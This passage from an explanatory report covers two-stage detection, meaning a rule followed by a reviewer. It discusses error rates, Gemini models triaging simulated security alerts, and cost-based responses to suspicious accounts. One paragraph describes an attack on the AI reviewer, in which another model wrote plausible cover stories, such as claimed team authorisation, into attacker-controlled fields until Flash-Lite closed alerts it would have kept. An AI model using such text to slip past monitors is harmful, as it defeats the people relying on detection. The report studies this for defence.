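| Looser rule and better reviewer, independent errors | 97 | 1,500 | 6% |

When the two stages make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, here 190 × 18 = 3,420. In the third row, whatever makes a legitimate record look suspicious to the rule also misleads the reviewer, who wrongly confirms half of the flagged legitimate records instead of 5%. Such shared errors are likely when the reviewer sees only the data the rule used.

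A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't catch bad ones the rule has passed and may clear bad ones it flagged, so adding a reviewer to an unchanged rule always risks more misses. To lower both errors, the rule must also flag more cases. In the last row, the rule catches 99% of illegitimate cases with a false alarm rate of 3%, and the reviewer confirms 98% of those it catches. This requires about 30,000 reviews instead of 5,100, nearly all of harmless records.

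The assumption that reviewers are careful is doubtful at that volume. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites interviews in which security analysts estimated that close to 99% of alarms were false. If tired reviewers confirmed only half of the illegitimate records they saw, the rule and reviewers together would miss about 50 of the 100, ten times as many as the rule alone.

A language model avoids mistakes caused by fatigue but makes others. Canale gave alerts from the simulated network to two of Google's models, which could close an alert as harmless before a person saw it. About half of the false alarms came from harmless activity in the simulation that looked malicious, such as backups.

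| | False alarms a day | From look-alike activity | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 16.0 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 2.0 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 3.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 12 of 39 |

The models were good at recognising the look-alikes, but they also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, they removed only about three or four false alarms for each attack they dismissed. But attacks were far more common in the simulation than in a real company. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the models' error rates stayed the same, the models would remove roughly 260 to 370 false alarms for each attack dismissed, which some companies might accept.

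Attackers can also influence the second stage. Canale had another model write text for fields an attacker would control, such as a command line or a stated justification, and retry after each failure. Within eight attempts, this led Flash-Lite to close 56% of the alerts it would otherwise have kept. Most of the successful texts were plausible cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised an urgent fix. A ticket number in a justification is weak evidence by itself, but looking up the ticket could provide evidence the attacker does not control.

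Both stages also did worse on unfamiliar types of attack. A complete system caught 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other types. When a small model was trained to review alerts, it wrongly closed 11% of those from attack types it had seen in training and 36% of those from types it had not. Multiplying the stages' average success rates would therefore overstate the protection against new attacks.

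The best results came from limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. In Canale's recommended system, the most suspicious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it is highly confident. With Gemini 4, this reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Of the 127 attacks detected, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the model missed none of the other 25. In a later test on new simulated data, it missed four of 23.

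### Matching the response to the certainty

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action that follows. Tepping's method of choosing the lowest-cost action can match the response to the evidence. The table applies this method to a suspicious account, using invented costs.

| Response | Cost if legitimate | Cost if illegitimate | Cheapest when the chance of illegitimacy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.25% |
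| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 600 | 0.25% to 2.2% |
| Delay the action | 10 | 200 | 2.2% to 17% |
| Restrict the account | 40 | 50 | 17% to 76% |
| Remove the account | 200 | 0 | above 76% |

If the only choices were to do nothing or remove the account, removal would have the lower expected loss once the chance that the account is illegitimate reached about 17%. Five in six accounts removed at that level would be legitimate. With milder responses available, removal becomes the best choice only when the chance reaches 76%. At a chance of 20%, restricting the account has an expected loss of 42, compared with 160 for removing it.

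Asking can also produce new evidence if the answer is hard to fake. A missing answer is usually weak evidence, as Wisconsin's unreturned postcards showed, so a rule should not move an account from "ask" to "remove" just because a deadline has passed.

Agent Detector records weak findings without telling the user. When it has stronger evidence of an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice with the company's policy, which they must acknowledge, but it never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most employees who run such agents mean well and that blocking would push them towards tools the company can't see. The notice returns at every hourly scan while the agent is detected, even after the user has acknowledged it, and Canale and Soulis recognise that people may tire of it.

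Stronger responses are sometimes worth the risk because they are fast. In Canale's simulation, automatically isolating suspected attackers stopped 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six human reviews a day. Having a person review every alert stopped 32, but with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless look-alikes. Canale would reserve automatic action for cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. That could include pausing an agent for a few minutes, but not cancelling a voter's registration just before an election.
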